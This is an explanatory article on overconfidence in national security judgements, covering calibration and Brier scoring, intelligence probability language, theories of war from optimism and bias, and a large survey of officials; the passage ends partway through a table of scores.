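# Overconfidence and intuitive judgement in national security decisions, and why rare high-stakes events are hard to assess

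## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

Overconfidence means being more certain of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. In national security, such judgements include whether an attack will succeed, whether a foreign government is building a nuclear weapon, and how that government would respond to a strike. Officials make them with incomplete information and often in a hurry. Too much certainty can lead a government into a war it loses. Underconfidence, the opposite fault, can lead it to pass up an action that would have worked. Scholars disagree about which fault is more common among officials, partly because both are hard to measure.

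Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, shows why a single judgement is hard to assess with the example of a general who gives a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses it. The general may have judged badly, or may have judged well and been unlucky, and one battle isn't enough to tell which. The same would be true if the general had won. The usual remedy is to score many judgements together. If generals win about 70 of every 100 battles to which they gave a 70 percent chance, then 70 percent was the right estimate.

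The 70 percent describes a degree of belief, meaning how strongly the general expects to win given what the general knows. It can't describe how often that battle ends in victory, because the battle happens only once. People can also hold degrees of belief about present facts. In 2011 Osama bin Laden either was or was not living in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad. American officials didn't know, and as Friedman points out, any probability they gave described their own belief.

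### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people assign to statements match how often those statements turn out to be true. Researchers usually plot it as a curve, with the assigned probability on the horizontal axis and the share of statements given that probability that were true on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration gives a straight line at 45 degrees. Overconfidence gives a flatter curve, because things people call 90 percent likely happen less often than that, and things they call 10 percent likely happen more often.

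Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarized typical results from early laboratory work. When people put their chance of being right at 70 percent, they were right about 60 percent of the time, and at 90 percent, about 75 percent of the time. People were willing to bet money on answers they called certain, but about one in five of those answers was wrong.

Low probability estimates can be overconfident, just as high ones can. Giving an event a 10 percent chance means giving a 90 percent chance that it won't happen. An official who repeatedly assigns low probabilities to dangers that then occur is overconfident.

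To be useful, a forecaster needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that prove true than to things that prove false. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. That 30 percent is the base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind happens across comparable cases. A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example by giving 95 percent to everything true and 80 percent to everything false.

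The most common single measure of accuracy reflects both skills and comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters would tailor their forecasts to whatever scoring system their employers used instead of saying what they believed. He proposed a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average of these penalties, so lower is better. Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores ran from 0 to 2, twice the scale now in general use. On the current scale, a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, whatever happens.

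Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. If an event has a true chance *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the expected penalty works out as:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The left-hand part comes from the unpredictability of the event, so the forecaster cannot change it. The right-hand part is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Brier wrote that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

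Suppose an official makes 100 predictions, gives each a 90 percent chance of coming true, and 60 of them do. Each success scores 0.01 (the square of 0.1) and each failure scores 0.81 (the square of 0.9), so the average, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Saying 60 percent every time would have scored 0.24. Even saying 50 percent every time, which expresses complete ignorance, would have scored 0.25, better than the official did despite being right more often than wrong.

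*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) uses a standard formula that splits the Brier score into its sources. The formula starts with the uncertainty of the events themselves (the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate), subtracts a credit for discrimination, and adds a penalty for poor calibration. In the table below, four imaginary officials assign probabilities to the same 100 predictions. The last official can tell the stronger predictions from the weaker ones, and gives 90 percent to 50 predictions, of which 45 come true, and 30 percent to the other 50, of which 15 come true.

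| Stated probability | Uncertainty of events | Discrimination credit | Calibration penalty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 percent | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Always 60 percent | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90 percent for half, 30 percent for half | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 |

One weakness of the Brier score for rare disasters is that it barely distinguishes a small risk from none. If an event has a 1 percent chance, a forecaster who says 1 percent can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible can expect 0.0100. For a government deciding whether to risk a nuclear exchange, the difference between those two forecasts is enormous.

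### Three meanings of one word

Researchers have used "overconfidence" to mean three different things. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes them with examples from a ten-question quiz.

- **Too much certainty.** A hundred students are each at least 90 percent sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five.
- **Overrating one's own performance.** A student thinks she got five answers right and got three.
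- **Ranking oneself too high against others.** A student thinks hers was the best score in the class, when half the class beat her.

From here on, "overconfidence" by itself means too much certainty. Friedman uses the word this way, but some of the best-known research on war is about leaders and players who overrate their own abilities.

The distinction matters because the three kinds of overconfidence don't rise and fall together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overrate their own performance but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underrate their performance but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain that people have imperfect information about their own results and even poorer information about everyone else's, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected five right answers and got two might guess that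 she got three and the rest of the class got four, which overrates her own score but still puts her below average.

Too much certainty is the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence. Moore and Healy's review found many cases where the other two reversed, but found that excess certainty varied only in degree. A standard test asks people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that such ranges contain the correct number as little as half the time.

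Many experiments can't distinguish being too sure of an answer from overrating one's own performance. When people choose between two answers and say how sure they are of their choice, being too sure is the same as overrating their chance of being right.

### Hard questions and quick answers

How much overconfidence a study finds depends heavily on how hard its questions are. People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, less so on easier ones, and sometimes underconfident on very easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and they have argued for decades about its cause. Some attribute it to how people think, others to how experimenters choose questions or to random error in people's answers.

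*The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) works out the mathematical conditions for the hard-easy effect and concludes that all types of judges show it almost always. For example, someone who is "75 percent" sure of every answer will be overconfident by 15 points on a hard set of questions, where 60 percent of their answers are right, and underconfident by 15 points on an easy set, where 90 percent are right, even though their thinking hasn't changed. So a finding that one group is more overconfident than another means little unless both faced questions of similar difficulty, and a researcher who picks tricky questions will find more overconfidence than one who doesn't.

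The time and effort behind an answer also matter. An intuitive judgement is a person's quick impression before working through the evidence, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "thinking fast". A deliberate judgement comes after some work, such as comparing rival explanations or debating with colleagues. Most surveys and quizzes capture intuitive judgements, while intelligence reports are closer to deliberate ones. Friedman argues that intuition matters even when officials have time to deliberate, because first impressions anchor their later conclusions, and that in a fast-moving crisis they may have time for little else.

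### Words in place of numbers

Officials seldom talk in percentages. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording, and found that they had agreed to the same phrase with odds in mind that ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

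Kent proposed a fixed table of words and odds but met considerable resistance. According to Dhami and Mandel's *Words or numbers?* (2021), intelligence organisations set rules for expressing probability after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war, and nearly all of them chose standard words over numbers. The American ranges below come from the *Analytic Standards* (2015) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British ranges come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

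| Term | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (US), remote chance (UK) | 1–5% | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely (US), highly unlikely (UK) | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance (US), realistic possibility (UK) | 45–55% | 40 to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Very likely (US), highly likely (UK) | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95 to under 100% |

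Researchers can use ranges like these to score judgements expressed in words. If statements that analysts call "almost certain" turn out false one time in five, the analysts are overconfident. But readers who don't have the tables to hand may interpret the words differently. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, the readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32 percent on average. Printing the numbers in brackets after the words raised the overlap to 66 percent.

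Both governments distinguish likelihood from what they call analytical confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, or call a coup "likely" with low confidence because the only source is doubtful. "High confidence" in an intelligence report therefore doesn't mean "very probable", though it is easy to read it that way. The American rules forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

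### When there is nothing to score against

Analysts can't put even a rough number on some questions. Kent gave the example of a new airfield photographed from the air. Somebody knows whether it is a military airfield, and the evidence might support a 90 percent probability that it is. But the country's leaders may not have decided whether to lengthen the runways later, in which case nobody knows. When a matter was important but the evidence didn't support any odds, Kent wanted analysts to write "possible" without giving a number.

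The wider problem is now called deep uncertainty, which means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A coin toss is uncertain, but everyone agrees how coins behave. Two advisers arguing over whether a strike would topple a foreign government or rally its people may disagree about how that society works and how bad each result would be. Each can still state a degree of belief, but they have no agreed way of deriving it.

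Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score all require ground truth, the outcome or fact against which a judgement is scored. In national security, ground truth can be missing for three reasons.

**The event is too rare.** There is no series of nuclear wars to check forecasts against, and even large conventional wars are few and differ from one another. Brier's colleagues, by contrast, could check their rain forecasts every few hours.

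National security judgements can be hard to score because people can argue for decades over whether an intervention succeeded, and governments keep many of the most important ones classified. Vague wording also makes scoring harder, even when forecasts use numbers. Mandel and Barnes studied numerical forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found that about 20 percent had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analysts hadn't defined the event sharply enough.

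**Acting on a forecast can make it impossible to check.** Suppose an adviser gives an 80 percent chance that a hostile state will build a bomb within two years unless someone attacks it. If the attack goes ahead, no one will learn whether the state would otherwise have built the bomb. Mandel and Barnes note a similar problem in medicine, where doctors whose patients recover have little reason to question their forecasts. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

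A strike meant to head off a nuclear war can run into all of these at once.

How well researchers can measure overconfidence depends on the ground truth they have. They have some theoretical expectations about when intuition deserves trust and why wars so often begin in optimism. They can directly score the judgements in a survey that nearly 2,000 officials took between 2015 and 2023, in real intelligence forecasts and public forecasting tournaments, and in many experiments. For nuclear war, they have only rare-event statistics and expert estimates, which nobody can yet score. For decisions to use force, they have detailed histories of single cases, along with studies in which researchers compare many past interventions and try to work out what would have happened without them.

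## When intuition can be trusted, and why theories of war expect optimism

Some professionals make excellent snap judgements, while others make bad ones and feel just as sure of them. The psychologist Gary Klein built his career on studying experts whose intuition served them well, and Daniel Kahneman built his on experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to argue when they set out to write about their differences, but found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes the conditions under which intuition can be trusted, few of which are met by a decision to go to war.

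### Fire commanders and officer candidates

In his early work, Klein studied commanders of firefighting companies, who have to act before they can list their options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though Klein and his colleagues had guessed that they would narrow the choice to two and compare them. They recognized the kind of fire in front of them from patterns they had learned over more than a decade, and a plausible course of action came to mind. They then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed to work, they went ahead, and if they saw a flaw, they tried to fix it. They turned to the next idea only when they couldn't easily fix the flaw. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making, and researchers have since found it in other fields, including military command.

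Kahneman's formative experience was less encouraging. As a young man in the Israel Defense Forces, he assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. Each time, he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and was sure he could predict how that person would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he was just as confident when he judged the next candidate. He named this feeling the illusion of validity.

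Kahneman and Klein think that good and bad hunches both come from memory. Something in the situation brings to mind stored knowledge or a loose association, and nothing about the resulting answer shows which of the two produced it. People's confidence depends heavily on how well their information fits together and much less on how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence tends to make them too sure. For example, an intelligence analyst may be overconfident because five reports agree, when all five trace back to the same exile.

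### Regular cues and clear feedback

Kahneman and Klein judge whether an intuition can be trusted by looking at the setting, because the feeling of certainty is a poor guide. Skilled intuition can develop only where cues reliably indicate what will happen next, and where people can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably shows some early signs that it is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander has been to enough fires to learn them. Public information about a company is almost no help in predicting its share price, because traders will already have acted on it. A person can therefore pick shares for twenty years and become very confident without gaining any skill.

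Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them. A government can make a similar mistake if it suspects a neighbour of hostile plans, masses troops on the border as a precaution, and takes the neighbour's alarmed response as proof.

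An infantry captain deciding from which side to approach a defended village can get information from the ground, the sound of firing and the behaviour of the troops. The captain has practised similar approaches in dozens of exercises and will know within hours whether this one was a good idea, which makes it possible to learn from experience. Even in such conditions, intuition can fail badly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the most advanced ships in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, and the navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress.

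A head of government deciding whether to start a war has probably never made such a decision before, and any feedback will be slow and disputed.

Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker, as an activity that is very uncertain but rich in valid cues, so good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success. They consider long-range political forecasting, like predicting share prices, close to impossible. A decision to go to war usually depends on both a judgement about warfare, such as whether an army can take a capital, and a long-range political forecast, such as who will govern the country five years later.

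The same adviser often answers both questions but may have real skill in only one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Intelligence analysts, one of their examples, get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, which builds their confidence, but the feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". It is hard for the analysts, or anyone listening to them, to tell where their skill ends.

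This account explains why officials might be too sure of themselves, but not why their mistakes would lean towards war. An unskilled judge could just as easily be too sure that a war would fail. Scholars who study the causes of war have several theories about why the mistakes would lean that way.

### Mutual optimism

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If both expect to win, neither will accept the terms the other offers.

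Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the idea with two states disputing $100, where a war would cost each of them $20. If they agree that they are evenly matched, each expects $30 from fighting (half of the $100, less the $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

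The room for a deal shrinks as optimism grows. With these costs, it disappears only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent, for example if each side puts its chances at 75 percent. A little optimism isn't enough to cause a war when war is expensive. If war cost each side the full $100, even two governments each certain of victory would do better to settle. Optimism about winning therefore can't by itself explain why anyone would start a war they expected to be ruinous. They would also have to be optimistic about the damage, or about the other side backing down.

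Fearon objects to Blainey's account because rational leaders shouldn't stay optimistic. Blainey himself blamed "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", which is a theory of irrational leaders. Fearon uses a strict definition of rationality, under which two people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Rational governments can therefore disagree only if each has secrets, such as a new weapon or a promise from an ally. But a rational leader also knows that the other side has secrets, and should distrust any estimate made without them. Both sides would gain by sharing their information and settling.

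States don't share what they know about their own strength and intentions, Fearon argues, because each has good reasons to mislead the other. A government may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. In 1914 German leaders could have asked the British whether Britain would fight, but they would have had little reason to believe the answer. Fearon also shows that two states can agree completely on who would win and still go to war because one misjudges how much the other cares about the dispute. War can also start because neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. Wars can therefore start without overconfidence.

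### A game of dice, and a reply

Fey and Ramsay (2007) took the objection further in *Mutual Optimism and War*, arguing that the other side's willingness to fight is itself information. They illustrate the point with a game.

Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then agree to a contest in which the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats more numbers than it loses to. But Bob reasons the same way and won't play with less than a 4, so if he agrees, Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work that out too, so a 5 can also at best tie. That leaves only sixes, and two sixes tie, so both players would just lose the fee. If both think it through, they never play, whatever they roll.

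Leaders who reasoned like this would take an enemy's readiness to fight as evidence that they had overestimated their own side or underestimated the enemy. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism can't cause a war between such leaders, or between some leaders who process information imperfectly. The proof assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that either side can choose a settlement instead, even when the other is standing firm.

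Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject the assumption that a government in a crisis can impose peace on an opponent who prefers to fight. They say it leads to a "substantively silly" result. If a contented state could always put off an attack by reopening talks, it would never need to concede anything, and its dissatisfied rival would be stuck for ever with terms worse than war.

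Their own model has one state make a final offer to a rival whose strength it doesn't know. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. A strong rival would win three wars in four, so it will accept no less than 65. A weak rival would win one in four, so it will settle for 15. The state making the offer can give up 65 and be sure of keeping 35. Or it can offer 15, which leaves it with 85 if the rival is weak but leads to a war worth 15 to it on average if the rival is strong. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rival is strong, the low offer is worth 64 on average, compared with a certain 35. So it makes the low offer and accepts a 30 percent risk of war.

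In this model, war happens only when the state making the offer is optimistic enough to gamble and the rival is in fact strong, which is why Slantchev and Tarar regard mutual optimism as a sound explanation after all. But the optimistic state needn't have misjudged anything, because its estimate of a 30 percent chance that the rival is strong could be perfectly calibrated. Over 100 such crises, it would fight about 30 wars against rivals stronger than it had hoped, and for each one historians could find documents showing that the government had underestimated the enemy.

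The dice game is still useful because it identifies a mistake real people may make. A leader who stops at Alice's first thought and never asks why the other side is willing to fight will go to war too often, and the proof does not guarantee that leaders will ask this question.

### Positive illusions

The political scientist Dominic Johnson argued in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that leaders are prone to what psychologists call positive illusions, just like everyone else. People tend to overrate their abilities, exaggerate their control over events, and feel safe from misfortunes that happen to others. Kahneman and Renshon (2009) collect some of the evidence in *Hawkish Biases*. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors rated themselves better than the average teacher at their institution. New business owners typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, though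 only about a third of small businesses succeed. Kahneman and Renshon add that the pattern may vary by culture, since Japanese participants in one study were much less optimistic about themselves than Canadians.

Most of this optimism is overrating oneself, which Moore and Healy distinguish from being too certain. A leader can overrate their own army and still be as unsure of the outcome as they should be.

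People often misjudge their own strength, even though those who do ought to lose out to those who don't. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) offers an evolutionary explanation. In its model, two individuals want the same resource. Each has only a rough idea of the other's strength, and claims the resource if it believes it is the stronger. If only one makes a claim, it gets the resource without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one takes the resource.

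Suppose the resource is worth 3 and a fight does each side damage worth 1. Winning a fight then brings a net gain of 2 and losing one brings a loss of 1, so fighting is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of winning is better than one in three. An individual that claims the resource only when it thinks it is stronger misses the contests where its chance is between one in three and one in two. One that overrates itself enters those contests, and sometimes gains a resource that a stronger but more timid rival has left unclaimed.

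Johnson and Fowler found that when errors in judging the rival vary smoothly, individuals who overrate themselves take over the population once the resource is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of a fight. Below that threshold, individuals who underrate themselves take over. Accurate self-assessment is stable only exactly at the threshold. The harder it is to judge a rival, the larger the most successful bias becomes. Johnson and Fowler therefore predict especially strong bias in international relations, and in dealings with untested leaders, novel technologies and rare events. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a simulation of competing states, those that overrated themselves also came to predominate, in part because they tried to conquer others more often and so accumulated more resources.

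The false belief is an advantage in Johnson and Fowler's model because individuals decide by asking whether they are stronger. An individual who weighed the odds against the payoffs could do just as well with accurate beliefs. Johnson and Fowler accept that the bias mimics this calculation, and suggest that evolution favoured it as a short cut that uses few resources. A government with a planning staff has less need of that short cut.

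The theory is also hard to refute with evidence of how people behave today. In the model, people who underrate themselves do better when the losses from a war would far exceed what anyone could gain. If leaders overrate themselves anyway, Johnson and Fowler can say that the leaders inherited the habit from a time when fights led to smaller losses.

States fear each other in peacetime, but their leaders are often optimistic on the eve of war. Johnson and Dominic Tierney explain this change in *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), drawing on psychological experiments. People are fairly balanced while weighing a choice, but become much more prone to bias once they have made it. On this theory, a cabinet's estimates should get worse once its members feel that war is settled, which may be some time before anyone announces it.

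### Biases that favour hawks

In 2007 Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon wrote in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that they had reviewed the errors psychologists had documented in recent decades and found that almost all of them would make a hawk's advice sound more convincing than it should. *Hawkish Biases*, their longer version, covers seven of these errors.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Expected effect in a conflict |
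|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | Overrate their own abilities and prospects | Each side expects to win |
| Fundamental attribution error | Explain what others do by their character, and overlook their circumstances | A rival's defensive move looks like proof of hostility |
| Illusion of transparency | Assume that others can see their motives | Leaders don't notice that they are frightening the other side |
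| Loss aversion | Feel a loss more than an equal gain | Fair exchanges look like bad deals |
| Risk seeking in losses | Gamble to avoid a certain loss | The losing side fights on |
| Pseudo-certainty | Treat something that may happen as if it will | Leaders refuse concessions that would matter only in a later war |
| Reactive devaluation | Think less of an offer because a rival made it | Good offers fail |

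Only the top row is about optimism. The attribution error makes leaders too pessimistic about what the other side wants. In a classic experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers thought. Even when they knew the writers had been told which side to take, they largely assumed the writers believed what they had written. Interviews with political activists in five Middle Eastern countries found the same habit in a real conflict. The activists attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to character and their friendly acts to circumstances. Nothing an adversary does can reassure someone who thinks this way.

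The list describes leaders who underestimate their chances of living with an enemy and overestimate their chances of beating it, and both mistakes make war look better than the alternative.

Most of Kahneman and Renshon's evidence comes from experiments that had nothing to do with conflict, and they say that nobody can prove that a bias caused any particular decision. They offer their list of biases as hypotheses for historians to check. They also concede that suspicion is sometimes right, and that more of it would have served European politicians well in the 1930s.

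A harder problem is predicting which way each bias will push a decision. Loss aversion makes governments reluctant to give up territory, but it could also make them reluctant to lose soldiers. Optimism can make leaders expect too much from a war or, as Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge, from negotiations. Researchers have since tested some of these biases in experiments on individuals and groups making foreign policy choices.

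### The strategist's curse

Optimism can also arise without any bias. Governments usually consider several plans and choose the one that looks best, which is often the one they have overestimated most. The political scientist Dan Altman calls this the strategist's curse.

Suppose a government has five plans for a war, each with a true 50 percent chance of success. Its advisers are unbiased, meaning they are as likely to guess too low as too high. Their errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two-thirds of their estimates fall between 35 and 65 percent. If they estimate the plans' chances at 41, 47, 52, 58 and 69 percent, the government picks the plan rated at 69 percent.

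If the government did this many times, the best-looking of the five plans would appear, on average, to have a 67 percent chance of success. (The largest of five random draws from a bell curve averages about 1.16 standard deviations above the middle, and 1.16 times 15 is about 17.) That plan would still succeed only half the time. The other four would appear, on average, to have a 46 percent chance, slightly below their actual chance.

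More options make the curse worse, and so do larger errors.

| Number of plans considered | Average estimate for the chosen plan, errors of 5 points | Average estimate for the chosen plan, errors of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 53% | 58% |
| 5 | 56% | 67% |
| 10 | 58% | 73% |

Some plans really are better than others, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the plans' true chances of success also varied around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the chosen plan would appear to have a 75 percent chance when its true chance was about 62 percent.

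Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proved the general result for decisions of any kind. People who take unbiased estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment. Choosing the plan that looks best is still right, but the chooser should mark its estimate down towards the base rate rather than go on believing it. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as if unaware of this effect, and so were too optimistic about the options they chose.

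The strategist's curse should be worst for unfamiliar kinds of war, because errors are largest there. It may also act several times in one decision. A planning staff picks its most promising idea, a minister picks from the ideas of rival staffs, and of all the governments with a grievance, the one that attacks has probably overestimated its chances. The Strategy Bridge's *The Fallacy of the Short, Sharp War* examines plans for quick victory in Germany before 1914, Japan in 1941 and the United States before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and blames optimism and a selective use of history. The curse could have produced some of that optimism even if the planners had been scrupulous.

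### The case for rational or cautious officials

Many scholars of international relations expect governments to judge well. Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and the need for security, point out that misjudging a war can ruin a nation, which gives officials a strong motive to get their facts right. In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that states are rational most of the time. They count a decision as rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and emerges from genuine debate, even if it turns out badly. Friedman and Zeckhauser list them among the scholars who think President Lyndon Johnson's decision to fight in Vietnam was reasonable, but note that others disagree.

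Mearsheimer and Rosato are right that a bad result doesn't prove a bad decision, as when a general gives victory a 70 percent chance and then loses. But their standard does little to test calibration. A cabinet could debate a credible theory for weeks and still assign a 90 percent probability to events that happen 60 percent of the time. High stakes don't provide feedback either. A president may badly want to know how a foreign society will react to an invasion but have no way of learning to predict it.

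Genuine debate also depends on the kind of government. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* points out that personal dictators lead many of the newer nuclear powers, and that institutions and public opinion do less to restrain their biases.

Other scholars think that national security professionals are, if anything, too careful. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman cites Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy who has contrasted impatient politicians with cautious soldiers, and Gregory Treverton, who once chaired the US National Intelligence Council. This view is plausible because an analyst who confidently predicts a coup that never happens can be criticized for years, so it is safer to write that a coup is "possible", which is hard to fault whether or not one happens.

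But soldiers could be less eager for war than politicians and still be just as overconfident, because caution about using force is different from caution in judgement. A general who opposes an intervention because he is certain it will fail is giving cautious advice, but he is overconfident if he gives a 2 percent chance of success to operations that succeed one time in five.

### How data could tell the theories apart

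Several of these theories could be true at once, but they don't all predict the same errors.

| Theory | What researchers should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Klein's conditions | Officials judge well where feedback is quick and clear, and experience helps little with long-range political questions | Veterans who clearly beat novices at long-range political forecasting |
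| Mutual optimism | The two sides' chances, as each sees its own, add up to far more than 100 percent before wars, and to less in crises that end peacefully | Equal optimism in both kinds of crisis |
| Fearon's private information | Estimates converge when secrets come out | Governments that share all their intelligence and still disagree about who would win |
| Positive illusions | Officials overrate their own side, most of all in unfamiliar situations | Errors that are no larger for their own side than for foreign countries |
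| Hawkish biases | Officials overestimate both the enemy's hostility and their own chances of victory | Errors that lean towards trust or defeat as often as not |
| Strategist's curse | Officials overestimate the plans they choose and slightly underestimate the ones they reject | Equal overestimation of chosen and rejected plans |
| Realist claim about high stakes | Calibration improves as the stakes rise | The same overconfidence at every level of stakes |
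| Professional caution | Things that officials call 70 percent likely happen more often than that | Things they call 70 percent likely happen less often |

The strongest-sounding historical evidence for optimism doesn't pass these tests. A commentary on the war in Ukraine from RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's finding that some false optimism came before every major war since 1740. But a list of wars can't show whether leaders were just as optimistic in the crises they settled without war. It also includes every case in which a government took a sensible risk and was unlucky.

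One way around this is to find something that should have caused optimism and see whether wars followed. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub's study of secret alliances, which took this approach. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent realizes, so both can expect to do well in a war. Bas and Schub concluded that this mutual optimism contributes to conflict. Their result supports the theories based on private information, but it doesn't show whether the leaders were overconfident, because a government that doesn't know about an alliance can't be faulted for leaving it out of its estimates.

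The obvious test of the strategist's curse would compare the results of adopted and rejected plans, but nobody carries out the rejected ones. Researchers can much more easily check whether officials are overconfident in their judgements in general, because they can ask them about facts that are already known.

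## A survey of nearly 2,000 officials

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, asked 1,894 military officers and civilian officials questions of this kind between 2015 and 2023. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports his findings from their 63,130 judgements, by far the largest public collection of probability estimates from national security professionals. The officials were much too confident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time (Friedman gives 58 percent in the article's introduction).

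### Who took part

The participants were students at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and Norway's Defence Intelligence School. Officers who reach the rank of colonel in Canada, Europe and the United States normally have to take a graduate degree at a military college like these. Serving officers made up 73 percent of the sample, and the rest came from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. Americans made up 59 percent, but the students came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The NATO Defense College's class of 2022 included people from Iraq, Mongolia and Taiwan.

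Surveys of officials often get few replies. These colleges made the survey part of the course, each participant got personal feedback, and in most sessions more than 90 percent took part. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, the National War College was so pleased with the first session that it invited Friedman back, and the other colleges joined after past participants recommended it.

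Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most of the statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, or whether Saudi Arabia exported more oil than all other countries put together. A few were about the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The instructions told participants not to look anything up. Anyone who did would have made the group's judgement look better than it was.

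### How people who know something can score worse than people who know nothing

The officials were overconfident about what they thought unlikely as well as what they thought likely. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance of being true were true 32 percent of the time. They claimed complete certainty, 0 or 100 percent, in about one in seven numerical answers, and more than a quarter of those answers were wrong. Some military operations are worth attempting only if they are almost certain to succeed, so Friedman advises leaders to be wary of anyone who says a course of action is truly safe.

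The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of the officials did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50 percent" every time. Picking whole numbers between 0 and 100 at random would have scored 0.335 on average, and 16 percent of the officials did worse than that.

The officials still knew a good deal. Statements they thought likely were true much more often than statements they thought unlikely, a skill called discrimination. Overconfidence can cancel out this advantage. Suppose an official gives 90 percent to half the statements and 10 percent to the other half, and that, as in the survey, 57 percent of the first group and 32 percent of the second are true. The table shows what the official would score, and what the official would have scored with the same knowledge but less certainty.

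| Answer for the half that seem likely | Answer for the half that seem unlikely | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.310 |
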